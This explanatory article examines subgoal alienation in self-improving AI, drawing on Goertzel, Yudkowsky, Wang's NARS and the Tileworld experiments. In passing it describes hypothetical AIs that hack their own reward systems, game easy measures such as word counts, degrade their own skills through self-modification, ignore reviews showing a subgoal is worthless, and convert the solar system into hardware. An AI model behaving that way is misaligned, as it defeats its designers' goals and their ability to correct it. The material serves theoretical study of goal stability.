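# Subgoal alienation in self-improving AI: when a subgoal displaces the goal it was meant to serve

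## What subgoal alienation is

Subgoal alienation occurs when a system adopts a subgoal to serve another goal and keeps pursuing it after it no longer serves that goal. It happens to people, as when someone who wanted money for a purpose ends up wanting only the money. In artificial intelligence it matters most for systems that can change themselves, because they can carry such a subgoal into later versions and build on it.

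For example, a self-improving AI's main goal, which all its other goals exist to serve, might be to become more intelligent. A workable definition of intelligence, from Ben Goertzel's *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* (2002), is the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment. Intelligence growth is then an increase, all else equal, in the complexity of either the whole set of goals a system can achieve or the set of environments in which it can achieve them.

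A self-improving AI has good reason to learn a human language early on. It can then read textbooks, papers and manuals instead of rediscovering what people already know, and it can ask teachers questions and learn from their corrections. Most of the tools it might use to improve itself also come with instructions in human language. Learning a language therefore becomes a subgoal, which is a goal the system adopts because it expects this to help it reach another goal, called the parent goal. Here the parent goal might be intelligence growth itself or an intermediate step, such as reading a particular archive.

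But each new language adds less than the last. The first gives the system access to a large body of text, the second to a smaller one that overlaps with it, and the fortieth to very little that is new. A system whose language learning still served intelligence growth would eventually slow down and shift its effort to mathematics, experiments or a better memory. An alienated system would go on to learn dead languages and then dialects, using computing time it could have spent learning to prove theorems. If it were capable of self-modification, meaning changes to its own code, weights, memory or goals, it might delete planning skills to make room for more vocabulary and then judge each new version of itself by how many words it knew. It could be getting less intelligent by Goertzel's measure while an observer who looked only at its Finnish test scores saw steady progress.

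None of that behaviour proves alienation by itself, since the fortieth language might contain the only description of some useful technique. The subgoal is alienated if the system would keep studying languages even after learning that further study adds nothing to its intelligence. If it would stop, the subgoal still serves its parent goal, however eccentric the study looks from outside.

The essay *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* describes the healthy case with SuperClaude, an imaginary agent that is evaluating a product for a user. SuperClaude sorts the product's reviews into real and fake, useful and useless. When it finishes, it reviews why it was sorting them, which leads it back to the evaluation and then to the user's request. To trace these steps, it consults a derivation link, the stored record of which parent goal a subgoal serves and why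 the system expected the subgoal to help. In an alienated system, that link is missing, is out of date, or has no effect.

### Play, sex and money

Subgoal alienation occurs when a goal G1 arises as a subgoal of a goal G, then survives after G disappears or stays important after G loses importance. Goertzel (2008) gives this definition in a blog post, *Playing Around with the Logic of Play*. Goertzel thought that designers might want to minimize subgoal alienation in AI systems, and that it is common and strong in humans.

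He arrived at the idea by thinking about play. A system has a goal G that is slow or difficult to achieve, so it makes up an easier goal G1 that resembles G. It infers that achieving G1 will probably bring reward, because achieving G does and the two are similar. For example, G1 might be chess where G is military strategy, or roughhousing where G is real fighting. If working at G1 is also good practice for G, that is a further reason for the system to favour G1, or for evolution to favour it across a whole species. Years later, the system may have lost interest in G but still pursue G1.

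The inference passes reward from G to G1 only because G1 resembles G. It includes no prediction that G1 will help achieve G, and pursuing G1 may or may not provide useful practice. A playful goal therefore starts with a rather weak link to its parent, so it is not very surprising when the link breaks. Language learning in the running example is a harder case, because the system explicitly expected it to help when adopting it.

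Goertzel also applies the idea to evolution. In one example, Bob's love of playing with his puppy stems from the advantage his ancestors gained by enjoying play with their own young, though Bob himself may be sterile and dislike children. Goertzel's larger example is sex, which emerged as a subgoal of reproduction and, especially since birth control, has become a top-level goal for most adults (*Goals and Meta-Goals*, 2010).

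These cases are weak evidence about what happens inside a single mind. The parent goal of spreading genes, if "goal" is even the right word, belonged to the evolutionary process that made Bob. Bob never had that goal, so he could not have lost it. *Subgoal Stomp*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, uses the same evolutionary example but acknowledges that evolution is not an agent and that humans do not have genetic fitness as a goal, though they carry out adaptations that once raised it.

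Money is a better example, because the same person has both the original goal and the subgoal. Goertzel has known people who took well-paid but unrewarding jobs to save up for something else. Over time that other goal mattered less and less to them, and the job became an end in itself. LessWrong's example is someone who sets out to get rich to have a better life, but after years of effort cares only about money and takes little pleasure in what it buys.

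Goertzel points out that even here, the diagnosis of alienation can be wrong. Perhaps the high pay was the main goal from the start and the person was fooling himself about the rest. Goertzel separates explicit goals, which a system models itself as pursuing, from implicit goals, which an observer would infer from its actions. He gives his first company, Webmind, as an example of a mismatch. At the time, he believed he gave equal weight to making money and building advanced AI. Looking back, he puts the weights at roughly 30 for money and 70 for AI. His stated goals had never matched his real ones, so this was a mismatch without alienation. Telling self-deception from alienation requires a history of how the goals arose, which people mostly reconstruct from memory. An AI that kept its derivation links would have a record of it.

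### What becomes of the parent goal

Goertzel's definition joins two conditions with an "or", and the wider literature uses the same language for a third. Distinguishing the three helps because they leave a system in quite different positions.

A subgoal can persist after its parent goal is gone. Suppose the self-improving AI learned Latin to read one archive of manuscripts. It has now read them all, but it keeps studying Latin. Intelligence growth is still its top-level goal, and only the intermediate goal of reading the archive is gone. Goertzel's account from 2010 fits this case best: the subgoal persists after the system abandons the parent, and so becomes a top-level goal by accident. He adds that the goal system as a whole grows less consistent, since the new goal competes with the other top-level goals and progress on one can set back another. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating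 Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design for a benevolent AI, considers an extreme version in a footnote, where a mind completes a goal that can be fulfilled once and for all. The mind might then become inactive, act at random, or lock on to some subgoal that is still labelled "valid" because the label was never updated to reflect that the main goal is finished.

A subgoal can also outrank a parent goal that the system still holds. For example, intelligence growth may still be first in the stored list of goals while language learning gets the computing time. Goertzel's wording only partly covers this case, because he writes of G losing importance, and a subgoal can also overtake its parent by gaining importance. Yudkowsky raised the possibility in a 2000 message, which Dan Fabulich quotes and answers in *Re: Frontiers of Friendly AI* (2000). The best way to play chess is much the same whether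 an AI's main goal is friendly or hostile. An AI will therefore accumulate a lot of learned detail around subgoals such as chess and very little around the main goal, and Yudkowsky asked whether its later versions might come to prioritize the subgoals. Fabulich replied that they would, and that this was good, because he wanted the AI to work out its goals for itself.

A system can also lose the parent goal altogether. Goertzel (2002), in *Novamente goal system*, a mailing-list post about the AI he was building at the time, imagines a system whose chief goal is "Friendliness", Yudkowsky's word for benevolence towards humans. While modifying itself, the system makes a small error and becomes slightly worse at judging what is friendly. The next modification aims at this slightly wrong target, and the errors may add up. A system can lose its goal without making any error, too. In a thought experiment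 in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a machine with a goal concerning human souls begins by promoting compassion and church attendance, then comes to understand human beings well enough to conclude that there are no souls. Its main goal now refers to nothing. If it kept promoting church attendance anyway, that would be subgoal alienation.

In the running example, the AI might rewrite the module that measures its intelligence, and the new measure might give slightly too much weight to verbal tests, on which the system does well. After several rounds of rewriting, "more intelligent" means "better at languages" by the system's own measure, so it can no longer detect a conflict between the two.

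This last case borders on goal drift, which Goertzel described three days after the post on play, in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*. In goal drift, a system starts with one top-level goal, revises its own code many times, and ends up with different goals through side effects of the revisions. Drift is broader than alienation, because a main goal could drift while every subgoal was dropped or rederived to match it. Losing a parent goal counts as alienation only when a subgoal that served it remains and takes its place.

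These cases also differ in how easily they can be repaired. A system with a leftover subgoal can easily drop it once it checks what the subgoal was for. A system whose subgoal outranks a parent goal it still has can see the mistake, but seeing it may not change how the system spends its time. A system that has lost the parent goal has nothing internal to check the subgoal against, so the correction has to come from a backup copy or from people.

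### Subgoal stomps and other near relations

Much of the AI literature discusses this as "subgoal stomp", a term from Yudkowsky. His example is the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe. Someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and the AI kills everyone by turning all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware to work on it.

The LessWrong entry divides subgoal stomps into two types. In the first, the designer gives the AI the right main goal, but a bug later causes a subgoal to replace it. In the second, the designer gives the AI the wrong main goal, one that was only a means to what the designer cared about. For example, a designer who believes smiles are the most worthwhile aim tells an AI to maximise their number, and it tiles the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Similarly, a software manager pays her staff a bonus for every bug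 they find and fix, and her testers and developers work together to produce as many easy bugs as they can.

Of LessWrong's types, only the first, in which a subgoal replaces the main goal, is alienation. The smile-maximising AI never held smiles as a means to anything, so it has no parent goal or derivation link to lose. The link existed only in the designer's head, and Yudkowsky describes this as a lossy transmission that leaves out the parent goal's context. The bug bounty is close to what *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) calls specification gaming, in which a system exploits a poor choice of what its designers reward. Such a system could have the wrong main goal even if every subgoal still served it. Alienation is also broader than LessWrong's first type, since the Latin lessons can lose their parent goal while the main goal stays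 the same.

Yudkowsky divides subgoal stomps a little differently from the wiki. Both include the designer's error, but his other cause is short-sightedness, where the AI does not compute far enough ahead, or does not know enough, to notice that its plan wrecks the main goal. This is not alienation either, because the AI values the computing hardware only for the sake of the main goal and would stop if it saw the consequences. What Goertzel calls alienation appears in Yudkowsky's text mainly in a list of miscellaneous failures, as "out-of-date subgoals" that linger because a change to a higher-level goal has not yet reached them.

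The same reasoning separates an alienated subgoal from one that was merely ill-chosen. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "vertical alignment" for the fit between a subsystem's goals and higher-level goals. If the self-improving AI had begun with a language in which nobody has written anything useful, its subgoal would have lacked this alignment from the start, and better information would fix the problem. An alienated subgoal typically had the alignment and lost it, and better information may not restore it.

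Subgoal alienation also differs from losing a skill. An AI that forgets Portuguese while learning Polish has lost an ability, but its goals may be intact. Under alienation, the system usually keeps the ability and often improves it, because it keeps practising. Other skills can decline when language study crowds them out, but the alienated subgoal causes that decline.

### Three views of the problem

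Writers disagree about whether a system can avoid subgoal alienation. Pei Wang, who designed the reasoning system NARS, holds in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that "goal alienation" is inevitable in any truly intelligent system, because a system with limited knowledge and resources cannot keep every goal tied to its origin. He traces goal alienation to what the psychologist Gordon Allport called functional autonomy. Yudkowsky holds that a rational design prevents alienation. In the scheme summarised on the Alignment Forum's page *Creating Friendly AI*, a subgoal is only a belief about what leads to the main goal, so the system should drop the subgoal when it stops holding that belief. Goertzel expects goals to need continual maintenance as a system rewrites itself. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposes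 providing some of that maintenance through metagoals, which are goals about the system's own goals.

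## How a subgoal comes loose from its main goal

All three views assume that a subgoal gets its worth from the goals above it. We can therefore write down what a subgoal should be worth to a system at a given moment and compare this with how the system actually treats it.

### What a subgoal ought to be worth

For a subgoal S at time t, the proper value is

$$V_t(S) = \sum_{G} w_t(G)\,\bigl(P_t(G \mid S) - P_t(G \mid \text{not } S)\bigr)$$

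The sum runs over the parent goals of S. The weight $w_t(G)$ is how much parent goal G matters at time $t$. The first probability is the system's chance of reaching G if it pursues S, and the second is its chance if it spends the same effort on something else.

Suppose the self-improving AI is learning Latin for two reasons. It wants to know what an archive contains, a goal with a weight of 8, and Latin raises its chance of finding out from 0.1 to 0.6. It also wants a better model of grammar, a goal with a weight of 5, and Latin raises that chance from 0.5 to 0.7. Latin is then worth 8 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.2 = 5. Once the AI has read the archive, the first term drops to zero and Latin is worth 1. The same thing happens if someone publishes a translation, because the AI's chance of finding out without Latin rises to match its chance with Latin. If a new method of studying grammar would then succeed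 nine times in ten, the remaining term becomes 5 × (0.7 − 0.9) = −1, and learning Latin gets in the way of the goal it was supposed to serve.

The same formula, applied one level up, gives the weight of an intermediate goal, such as reading the archive, and the process repeats up to the main goal. An error near the top therefore affects every weight below it. When the main goal is a quantity, such as intelligence growth, the formula uses the expected amount instead of the probability.

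Subgoal alienation is a gap between this value and the priority S actually has. S's priority is how much computing time and memory it gets, and which goal the system favors when S conflicts with another, regardless of the system's official list of goals. Priority and value come in different units, so in practice we compare how S ranks on each. There is a gap if S uses computing time that would have done more good elsewhere.

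Some gaps between a subgoal and its main goal close as soon as the system examines them, and these are better described as lag. A gap is more than lag if it remains after the system examines it, as it would if the AI in the running example kept studying languages after learning that further study adds nothing.

An ideal reasoner would have neither kind. In a mailing-list message of June 2001, *Re: ethics is knowable*, Yudkowsky pointed out that one can always view such a system as having no subgoals, only individual decisions that it makes according to their predicted long-run results. It stores nothing that could persist after the reason for it is gone. Real systems do store subgoals, and they also predict badly, so a gap between a subgoal and its main goal can arise in at least six ways.

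### Old values and missing links

In the simplest case, the system works out the value of S once, stores the answer and keeps using it. There is good reason to do this because, as Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argued, deliberation takes time, and the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its assumptions. So a bounded agent, meaning one with limited time, memory and knowledge, settles on a plan and mostly stops reconsidering it.

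This route requires only that circumstances change after the calculation and that nothing prompts a new one. The plan itself makes a prompt less likely. In the planning architecture that Bratman and his co-authors proposed, which Cariani describes in detail in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, the agent by default ignores any option that conflicts with its current plans. An AI with Finnish scheduled for the evening would never compare it with a logic course at the same hour. Recalculation corrects a stale value, so an operator can identify one by having the AI work out again what language study is worth and seeing whether its priority drops at once.

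How much of this a designer could remove by having the system recalculate constantly depends partly on how much computation that takes. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues contrast two ways of putting a value on an action. A model-based system predicts what the action will do to the world and scores the prediction. A model-free system only looks up how much reward its present situation has tended to bring in the past, which takes vastly less computation. They doubt that even a powerful AI would have enough computing power to make full predictions for every line of thought, so they suggest a hybrid that uses stored values to guide thinking and full predictions to decide actions. That would protect against some rash acts. It would help less in the running example, because studying a language is mostly thinking, which the hybrid would leave to the stored values.

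The second route is the loss of the derivation link, which records the reason for a subgoal. Storing a subgoal's value takes one number, but storing the reason takes more, so a system short of memory may discard the reason. NARS does this by design. This route requires that the system discard links sooner than subgoals and that some subgoals outlast their parent goals. An operator can test for it by cancelling the parent goal. If the AI gives up on the archive but learning Latin keeps exactly the same priority, the link is gone or no longer has any effect.

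A lost link also makes later reviews harder. The system can no longer check one recorded reason, so it has to search its goals for anything Latin might be good for, and with enough goals it will nearly always find something. But by the formula, time spent on Latin is justified only if it is worth more than whatever else the AI could do with that time.

### Reward and measurement

On the third route, S becomes rewarding in its own right. Herd and colleagues write that, in people, whatever reliably predicts a reward becomes rewarding itself, as money does. They say the neuroscientist Read Montague considers this ability a human "superpower", but they also call it inherently dangerous, since people pursue wealth and even stamp collecting while their neighbours go hungry.

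An AI could acquire the same trait if it learned by reinforcement, if S came before reward often enough, and if the learning rule let S keep some value of its own as a predictor of reward. Many standard learning rules don't meet the last condition. They lower a predictor's value when the reward stops coming, so the AI is only slow to drop S. The gap becomes lasting when S itself is rewarded, as it would be if a designer had added a reward bonus for it. Unlike an AI acting on a stale value, this one keeps studying even after it recalculates and correctly reports that another language would add nothing to its intelligence.

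This trait can be beneficial. Herd and colleagues describe a Christian who loses his faith but still thinks that helping the poor is worthwhile, and who finds a new justification in moral philosophy or general decency. Helping the poor was strictly a subgoal, and he no longer holds the main goal it served, but few people would want him to stop. Herd and colleagues think the subgoal had acquired value of its own, and they suspect that this process keeps human values fairly stable when beliefs change. An agent with hardwired goals avoids subgoal alienation but is subject to what they call representation drift, in which it reinterprets the concepts that define its goals as it learns. An agent with the fixed goal of making people happy might start by pursuing it in conventional ways and later conclude that forcing heroin on them fits the definition better.

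The fourth route arises because progress on the subgoal is easier to measure than progress on the main goal. Intelligence growth, as defined earlier, concerns complex goals in complex environments, so measuring it properly means testing the AI on many kinds of task that it hasn't practised. That takes a long time and gives a noisy result, whereas a vocabulary test takes a minute. If the AI learns a thousand words every week, its word count rises steadily, even if each thousand adds half as much to its intelligence as the thousand before. An AI that puts its effort where it sees the most progress will therefore put it into learning languages.

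Recalculation doesn't help here, because the error is in the probabilities that go into the formula. The AI predicts that more words will make it more intelligent, and its evidence is the word count. This can happen only when the AI relies on a quick measure that keeps rising after further gains contribute little to the main goal. The error would show up as rising word counts alongside flat results on unfamiliar tasks. But someone has to run the slow test on those tasks to see this, and the slowness of that test caused the problem in the first place. If the AI's measure of intelligence has also drifted towards verbal skill, even its slow test will favour languages.

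### Skills, resources and self-modification

By its tenth language, the AI will have built a large dictionary, software for drilling grammar and a model of how languages are related, all of which make the eleventh easier to learn. That is a legitimate reason to learn more languages, and the formula already counts it, since the same effort now brings more benefit. Specializing does not by itself make an AI alienated.

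In the fifth route, a subgoal comes loose when the system allocates resources by past success instead of present value. NARS, like any system with limited resources, has less time for other goals when it works on one, and *A General Theory of Intelligence* describes it rewarding promising goals and penalising exhausting ones. If "promising" means that work on the goal has been going well, then progress in language study makes the system give it more time, which leads to further progress. An observer would see language study's share of computing time grow while the benefit per hour fell. A more direct check is to have the AI allocate its resources from scratch, using everything it knows now but ignoring the existing allocation, and see whether language study gets the same share.

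Self-modification, the sixth route, can make this permanent. An AI trying to run faster will sensibly begin with the parts it uses most, which are the language parts if it spends most of its time on languages. It may then choose between candidate versions by their results on its most frequent tasks, which are also language tasks. After a few rounds it is excellent at languages and has let its planning and mathematics decay. This can happen without any change to the AI's stated goals, as long as the tests for accepting a change lean towards S and nobody checks each change against the main goal.

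On this route, the AI gets worse at everything else, so the probability of making progress without S falls and the proper value of S rises. This closes the gap by raising the proper value of S rather than by lowering the value the AI gives it. For the AI as it now is, language study may really be the best way to grow, and an honest review would recommend it. The damage shows only when an operator gives the current AI and a stored earlier copy the same unfamiliar tasks and the earlier copy does better.

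Omohundro (2008) gives a reason to expect systems to guard against some of this. If a system changes the internal description of its goals in the wrong way, its later self will work against its current goals from then on. The system would now regard that as a disaster, so it will take great care over modifications. The argument holds for changes that the system recognises as changes to its goals, but speeding up a dictionary doesn't look like one. Omohundro also holds that modifications are unlikely to preserve goals that are only implicit in the structure of a complex program, and that systems will therefore want to make their goals explicit. The forum post *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* quotes this passage, and its writer admits to no longer understanding why this should be so. In the running example, making the goal explicit would solve at most half the problem, because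 "Become more intelligent" can be stored in a protected file while the machinery for recognising intelligence is spread across the modules that the AI is rewriting.

A system might also make the change on purpose. Herd and colleagues call it "motivation hacking" when an agent edits its own motivations to make them easier to satisfy. An AI that picks whatever action it expects to bring the most future reward could rewrite its reward system to reward every new word. An AI that judges the edit by its present goals would refuse, because it can foresee that nobody would then be working on intelligence growth. Herd and colleagues find this defence valid in the abstract but not entirely convincing, partly because it depends on model-based evaluation, which takes a lot of computation.

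### Ten weeks of language study

Reviewing constantly would be a mistake, even if review fixes at least some of these gaps. An invented example shows why, and roughly how big a mistake it would be.

Suppose the AI has ten weeks. Language study yields 10 units of intelligence growth in the first week, and the yield halves each week after that. Any other kind of learning yields a steady 3 units a week. By the formula, language study is worth 10 − 3 = 7 in the first week, 5 − 3 = 2 in the second and 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 in the third. The best plan is to study languages for two weeks and then switch, which gives 15 + 8 × 3 = 39 units. An AI that never switches gets about 20.

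The AI doesn't know these figures in advance. It learns them from a review at the end of a week, which uses 1 unit, and it switches if other learning would yield more the next week. The AI keeps reviewing on schedule until week 9, even after a switch, because it can't rule out that languages will become worthwhile again.

| Review every | Number of reviews | Switches after | Growth before costs | Net growth |
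|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 9 | week 2 | 39 | 30 |
| 2 weeks | 4 | week 2 | 39 | 35 |
| 3 weeks | 3 | week 3 | 38.5 | 35.5 |
| 4 weeks | 2 | week 4 | 36.75 | 34.75 |
| 5 weeks | 1 | week 5 | 34.4 | 33.4 |
| Never | 0 | never | 20 | 20 |

The AI that reviews every three weeks does best, although in week 3 it gains only 2.5 units from studying languages when it could have gained 3. It loses half a unit that week, but it does one fewer review than the AI on the two-week schedule, which saves a full unit. An observer who looked at it in week 3 would find a subgoal with more priority than it deserved, even though the AI was following the best of the six schedules.

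*The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2002) traces the general idea to the 1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary rationality from type II rationality. Type II rationality maximises expected benefit after accounting for the resources that deliberation uses, so some lag is rational by that standard.

The difference between the two-week and three-week schedules is small and depends on the assumptions. If a review used up less than half a unit, the two-week schedule would be better and no week would be wasted. The two-week schedule would also be better, by 38 to 37.5, if the AI could stop reviewing once it had switched. The case for reviewing at least once is much stronger. A single review after week 5 is better than none unless it uses up more than about 14 units, nearly five weeks' worth of other learning.

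The example also shows how some of the routes differ. Suppose an AI holds no reviews but keeps a running estimate of what language study yields, starting at 10 and moving halfway towards each new week's result. Its estimate drops below 3 after week 5, so it switches then and ends with 34.4, close to the results of the AIs that review on a schedule. If the estimate moves only a fifth of the way each week, the AI switches after week 8 and ends with about 26. Both AIs are slow to switch but recover, whereas an AI for which language study has become rewarding in itself does not. On the three-week schedule, it holds all three reviews and finds each time that other learning would yield more, but it ignores the finding and ends with 17, less than it would have had without the reviews.

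Delaying a switch can also make it correct not to switch. Suppose switching requires new tools, which reduce the total gain by 6 units. Before that deduction, switching gains about 19 units after week 2, just under 9 after week 7, and just under 6 after week 8. Switching is therefore still clearly worthwhile after week 2, but from the end of week 8 the AI should stay with languages. A reviewer would then be right to approve the subgoal, but only because nobody reviewed it earlier.

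### How often to reconsider: the Tileworld experiments

Researchers on planning agents studied the same trade-off in experiments unrelated to self-improvement. *Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot that scores points by pushing tiles into holes on a grid. The holes appear and disappear unpredictably, even while the robot is thinking. Experimenters can set how fast the world changes and how the robot decides when to think again.

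Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version, where the agent fills a hole just by walking to it. They compared agents that differed in how long they stuck to a plan. A "cautious" agent reconsidered at every clock tick, a "bold" one only when it had finished its current plan, and others after some fixed number of ticks. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured effectiveness as the share of available points an agent scored.

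Cariani sums up the result by saying that bold agents do better in a world that changes slowly, because they waste no time on deliberation, while cautious agents do best in one that changes very fast. This intuition is right, but it leaves out the time planning takes, which can cancel the advantage of caution.

*Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, a follow-up by Schut and Wooldridge, shows the effect of planning time. They ran the bold and cautious agents again on a grid 20 cells wide, with 25 runs of 15,000 time-steps per setting. Making a plan took 0, 1, 2 or 4 time-steps, and the rate of change ranged from 1 to 80. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better up to a rate of about 28, and the cautious agent did better beyond it. When planning took 4 steps, the cautious agent's performance suffered most because it made a new plan after every move.

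Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent that decided for itself when to reconsider. It compared the distance to its current hole with a rough estimate of what it might gain by reconsidering, based on how many new holes had probably appeared since it last deliberated. When planning took no time, it beat both of the other agents at every rate of change. When planning took a long time, it was about as effective as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. It also reconsidered more readily when the world changed faster, as the ten-week example would suggest, because an agent needs to recheck a subgoal sooner if the subgoal's value can fall quickly.

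Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, got a somewhat different result from a richer Tileworld, with fuel to manage, stockpiles to build and extra points for tiles of the right shape. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. The most committed agent had a higher average score than the least committed one at every rate, and its lead was largest in the middle of the range. The difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates.

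She explains that as the world speeds up, extra deliberation does more harm, which favours commitment, but so does missing an opportunity, which counts against it. Pollack never found the point where caution works better than commitment. That may be because her agents had more to think about each time they reconsidered, and the two studies' scales for the rate of change are not obviously comparable.

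The experiments support the claim that an agent can do better by sticking with a commitment for a while without checking it. They are much weaker evidence about subgoal alienation, for two reasons. First, the agents' main goal was a score that the experimenters fixed, so no hole could become an end in itself. Second, every plan in Tileworld finishes. Even the boldest agent reaches the place where its hole was within a few dozen steps, and then has to choose again. An open-ended subgoal such as learning languages has no last step, so an AI that reconsidered only on finishing its plan would never reconsider, and the subgoal would completely displace the main goal.

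Cariani objects to fixed schedules altogether, because whether an agent should reconsider ought to depend on how the world and the agent have changed, not simply on how much time has passed. But the check that triggers a reconsideration must take much less effort than the deliberation it triggers, or the agent might as well deliberate all the time. He proposes that an agent should reopen a question when some conflicting option looks good enough on at least one feature the agent can assess with almost no effort.

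Over the ten weeks, this approach does better than any schedule in the table. Suppose the AI can see what last week's language study yielded without holding a review, and holds a full review only when that figure drops below 3. It holds one review, after week 3, and ends with 37.5. The improvement depends entirely on watching the right figure. If the AI watched its weekly word count instead, the count would stay at a thousand, so the AI would never hold a review and would finish with 20.

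## The view that learning minds cannot avoid it

Better review schedules and triggers shorten the time a system wastes on a worthless subgoal, but Pei Wang doubts that any design could remove the problem without also removing intelligence. He makes his fullest case in *The self-organization of goals*, a section of his book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, and most of his argument follows from his conception of intelligence.

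Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. The shortage is permanent. A new problem can arrive at any moment and concern anything, and the system has to respond in time with whatever it knows. A program that sorts lists isn't intelligent by this standard, however fast it runs, because its programmer worked out beforehand what it should do in every case. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety research institute, wanted a broader definition that covered any efficient use of resources to achieve goals. Wang's definition excludes even AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power.

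Goertzel's definition, which the running example uses, has no such condition. A machine that never ran short of memory could be extremely intelligent by Goertzel's measure and not intelligent at all by Wang's.

### How NARS handles goals

Wang designed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, to work under this shortage. *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) explains that NARS can revise any of its beliefs in light of new evidence.

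NARS receives its original goals from outside and derives others itself. If A is one of its goals and it believes that B would lead to A to some extent, it can derive B as a goal. Wang counts people's innate drives as original goals and all their other goals as derived. An AI built like NARS could have "become more intelligent" as an original goal, but that goal would have no special authority over the others. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), Wang rejects the idea that a system logically derives all its other goals from a constant ultimate goal.

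Deriving a goal doesn't yet commit NARS to pursuing it. The system first adjusts a desire-value, which pools what all the goals it has considered imply about whether an event is desirable. A desire-value consists of two numbers between 0 and 1. The frequency $f$ is the share of the evidence that favours the event, and the confidence $c$ reflects how much evidence there is. NARS combines them into an expected desirability:

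$$d = c\,(f - 0.5) + 0.5$$

With no evidence, $c$ is 0 and $d$ is a neutral 0.5. NARS pursues the event only if $d$ exceeds a threshold.

This is a different kind of calculation from the value formula given earlier, which needs a weight for every parent goal and two probabilities for every subgoal. In *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI*, Wang and Hammer object to decision theory and reinforcement learning because both assume knowledge and resources that a general-purpose system won't have. They would presumably object to designing a mind around the formula, but an outside observer can still use it as a standard.

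A goal that passes the threshold has to compete for processing time. *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (Wang, Hammer and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which every competing item has a priority, which is its current claim on the system's time. Priority decays exponentially. Each item also has a durability, which sets how slowly its priority decays, and a quality, which sets the floor at which the decay stops. The items sit in a fixed-size container called a bag. The system draws items from the bag at random, favoring those with higher priority. When the bag is full, each new item replaces the one with the lowest priority.

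Achieving a goal is therefore rarely the reason the system stops pursuing it. Wang explains that NARS usually stops working on a task because the task's priority has fallen too low. A typical goal for such a system is "Learn languages", which has no natural end.

A derived goal competes on the same terms as its parent. *Goal Generation and Management in NARS* (Hahm, Xu and Wang, 2021) treats derived goals as independent motivation as well as means to their parents. Wang contrasts this with a subroutine in a conventional program, which runs only as part of the routine that called it and never continues after that routine ends.

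### Latin in NARS

Suppose the AI in the running example works this way, with a threshold of 0.75. It wants to read the archive and believes that Latin would help, so it derives the goal of learning Latin, with a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.5. The expected desirability is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.70, so the AI doesn't start learning Latin yet. Then its other project, a better model of grammar, provides equally strong and independent evidence in favour of Latin. Pooling the evidence leaves the frequency at 0.9 and raises the confidence to two thirds. The expected desirability is now about 0.77, so the AI starts learning Latin.

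Neither parent would have been enough alone. Once the AI has begun, it treats Latin as a goal in its own right, with its own budget. Wang, Hammer and colleagues suggest measuring an item's total budget as durability × (priority + quality) / 2. If reading the archive has a priority of 0.9, a durability of 0.3 and a quality of 0.3, its total is 0.18. Latin might have a priority of only 0.6 but a durability of 0.8 and a quality of 0.5, which gives 0.44. The archive is more urgent today, but Latin has the larger budget over the long run. Neither total determines how many hours the AI will spend.

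When the AI has read the last manuscript, the goal of reading the archive loses its priority, but this does not lower the priority of learning Latin. If the lessons go well, that priority may even rise, because the system rewards promising goals. Learning Latin can also produce subgoals of its own. The AI might take up Greek to understand Latin verbs better, a goal it did not derive from reading the archive.

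The same mechanisms also work against alienation. If the lessons go badly and no other goal requires Latin, the priority of learning it decays until another item displaces it from the bag. Wang's design also penalises goals that deviate from the rest. When memory runs short, the system deletes leftover subgoals along with the records of where they came from, so a subgoal can become alienated in NARS only if it keeps winning the competition for memory. Language learning has a good chance of doing so because its progress is steady and visible.

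The priority of "become more intelligent" also decays. Because goals in NARS may be temporary, Hahm, Xu and Wang suggest that someone simply re-enter them from time to time.

### Why Wang calls alienation inevitable

Wang's simplest argument is that a system with limited time and memory cannot remember how each of its goals arose, let alone review that history whenever it works on one of them.

He also thinks a system would often be wrong to drop a subgoal once the parent goal is gone. The parent may only be dormant, or other goals may have come to depend on the same subgoal. An AI that gave up Latin after finishing one archive would have to learn it again if somebody found a second. Because a system can't foresee what it will need, the loss of the parent goal is a poor guide to whether the subgoal is still useful.

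Even while the parent goal is active, its link to the subgoal is only as reliable as the belief behind it. Beliefs summarise past experience, and the future may not resemble it. Wang's example is a system with goal A that treats B as a step towards it, when achieving B makes A impossible. No system can rule this out without complete knowledge.

A designer might respond by allowing only subgoals the system can prove consistent with its original goals. Wang accepts that someone could build this, but thinks the result would be an ordinary computer that does only what its users literally ask. Because the textbooks might all be wrong, the AI in the running example could never prove that learning its first human language would make it more intelligent, so it would never start learning one.

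Wang also doesn't think we should want to be rid of alienation. Art, music and games were probably once means to something else, and people now enjoy them for their own sake. Many of the people who achieve most in science, sport or business enjoy the activity itself rather than the money or fame. He says one can argue that the motives that set humans apart from other animals are the ones that have moved furthest from their biological roots. He concludes that alienation is inevitable in any truly intelligent system and that "to ban it means to ban intelligence".

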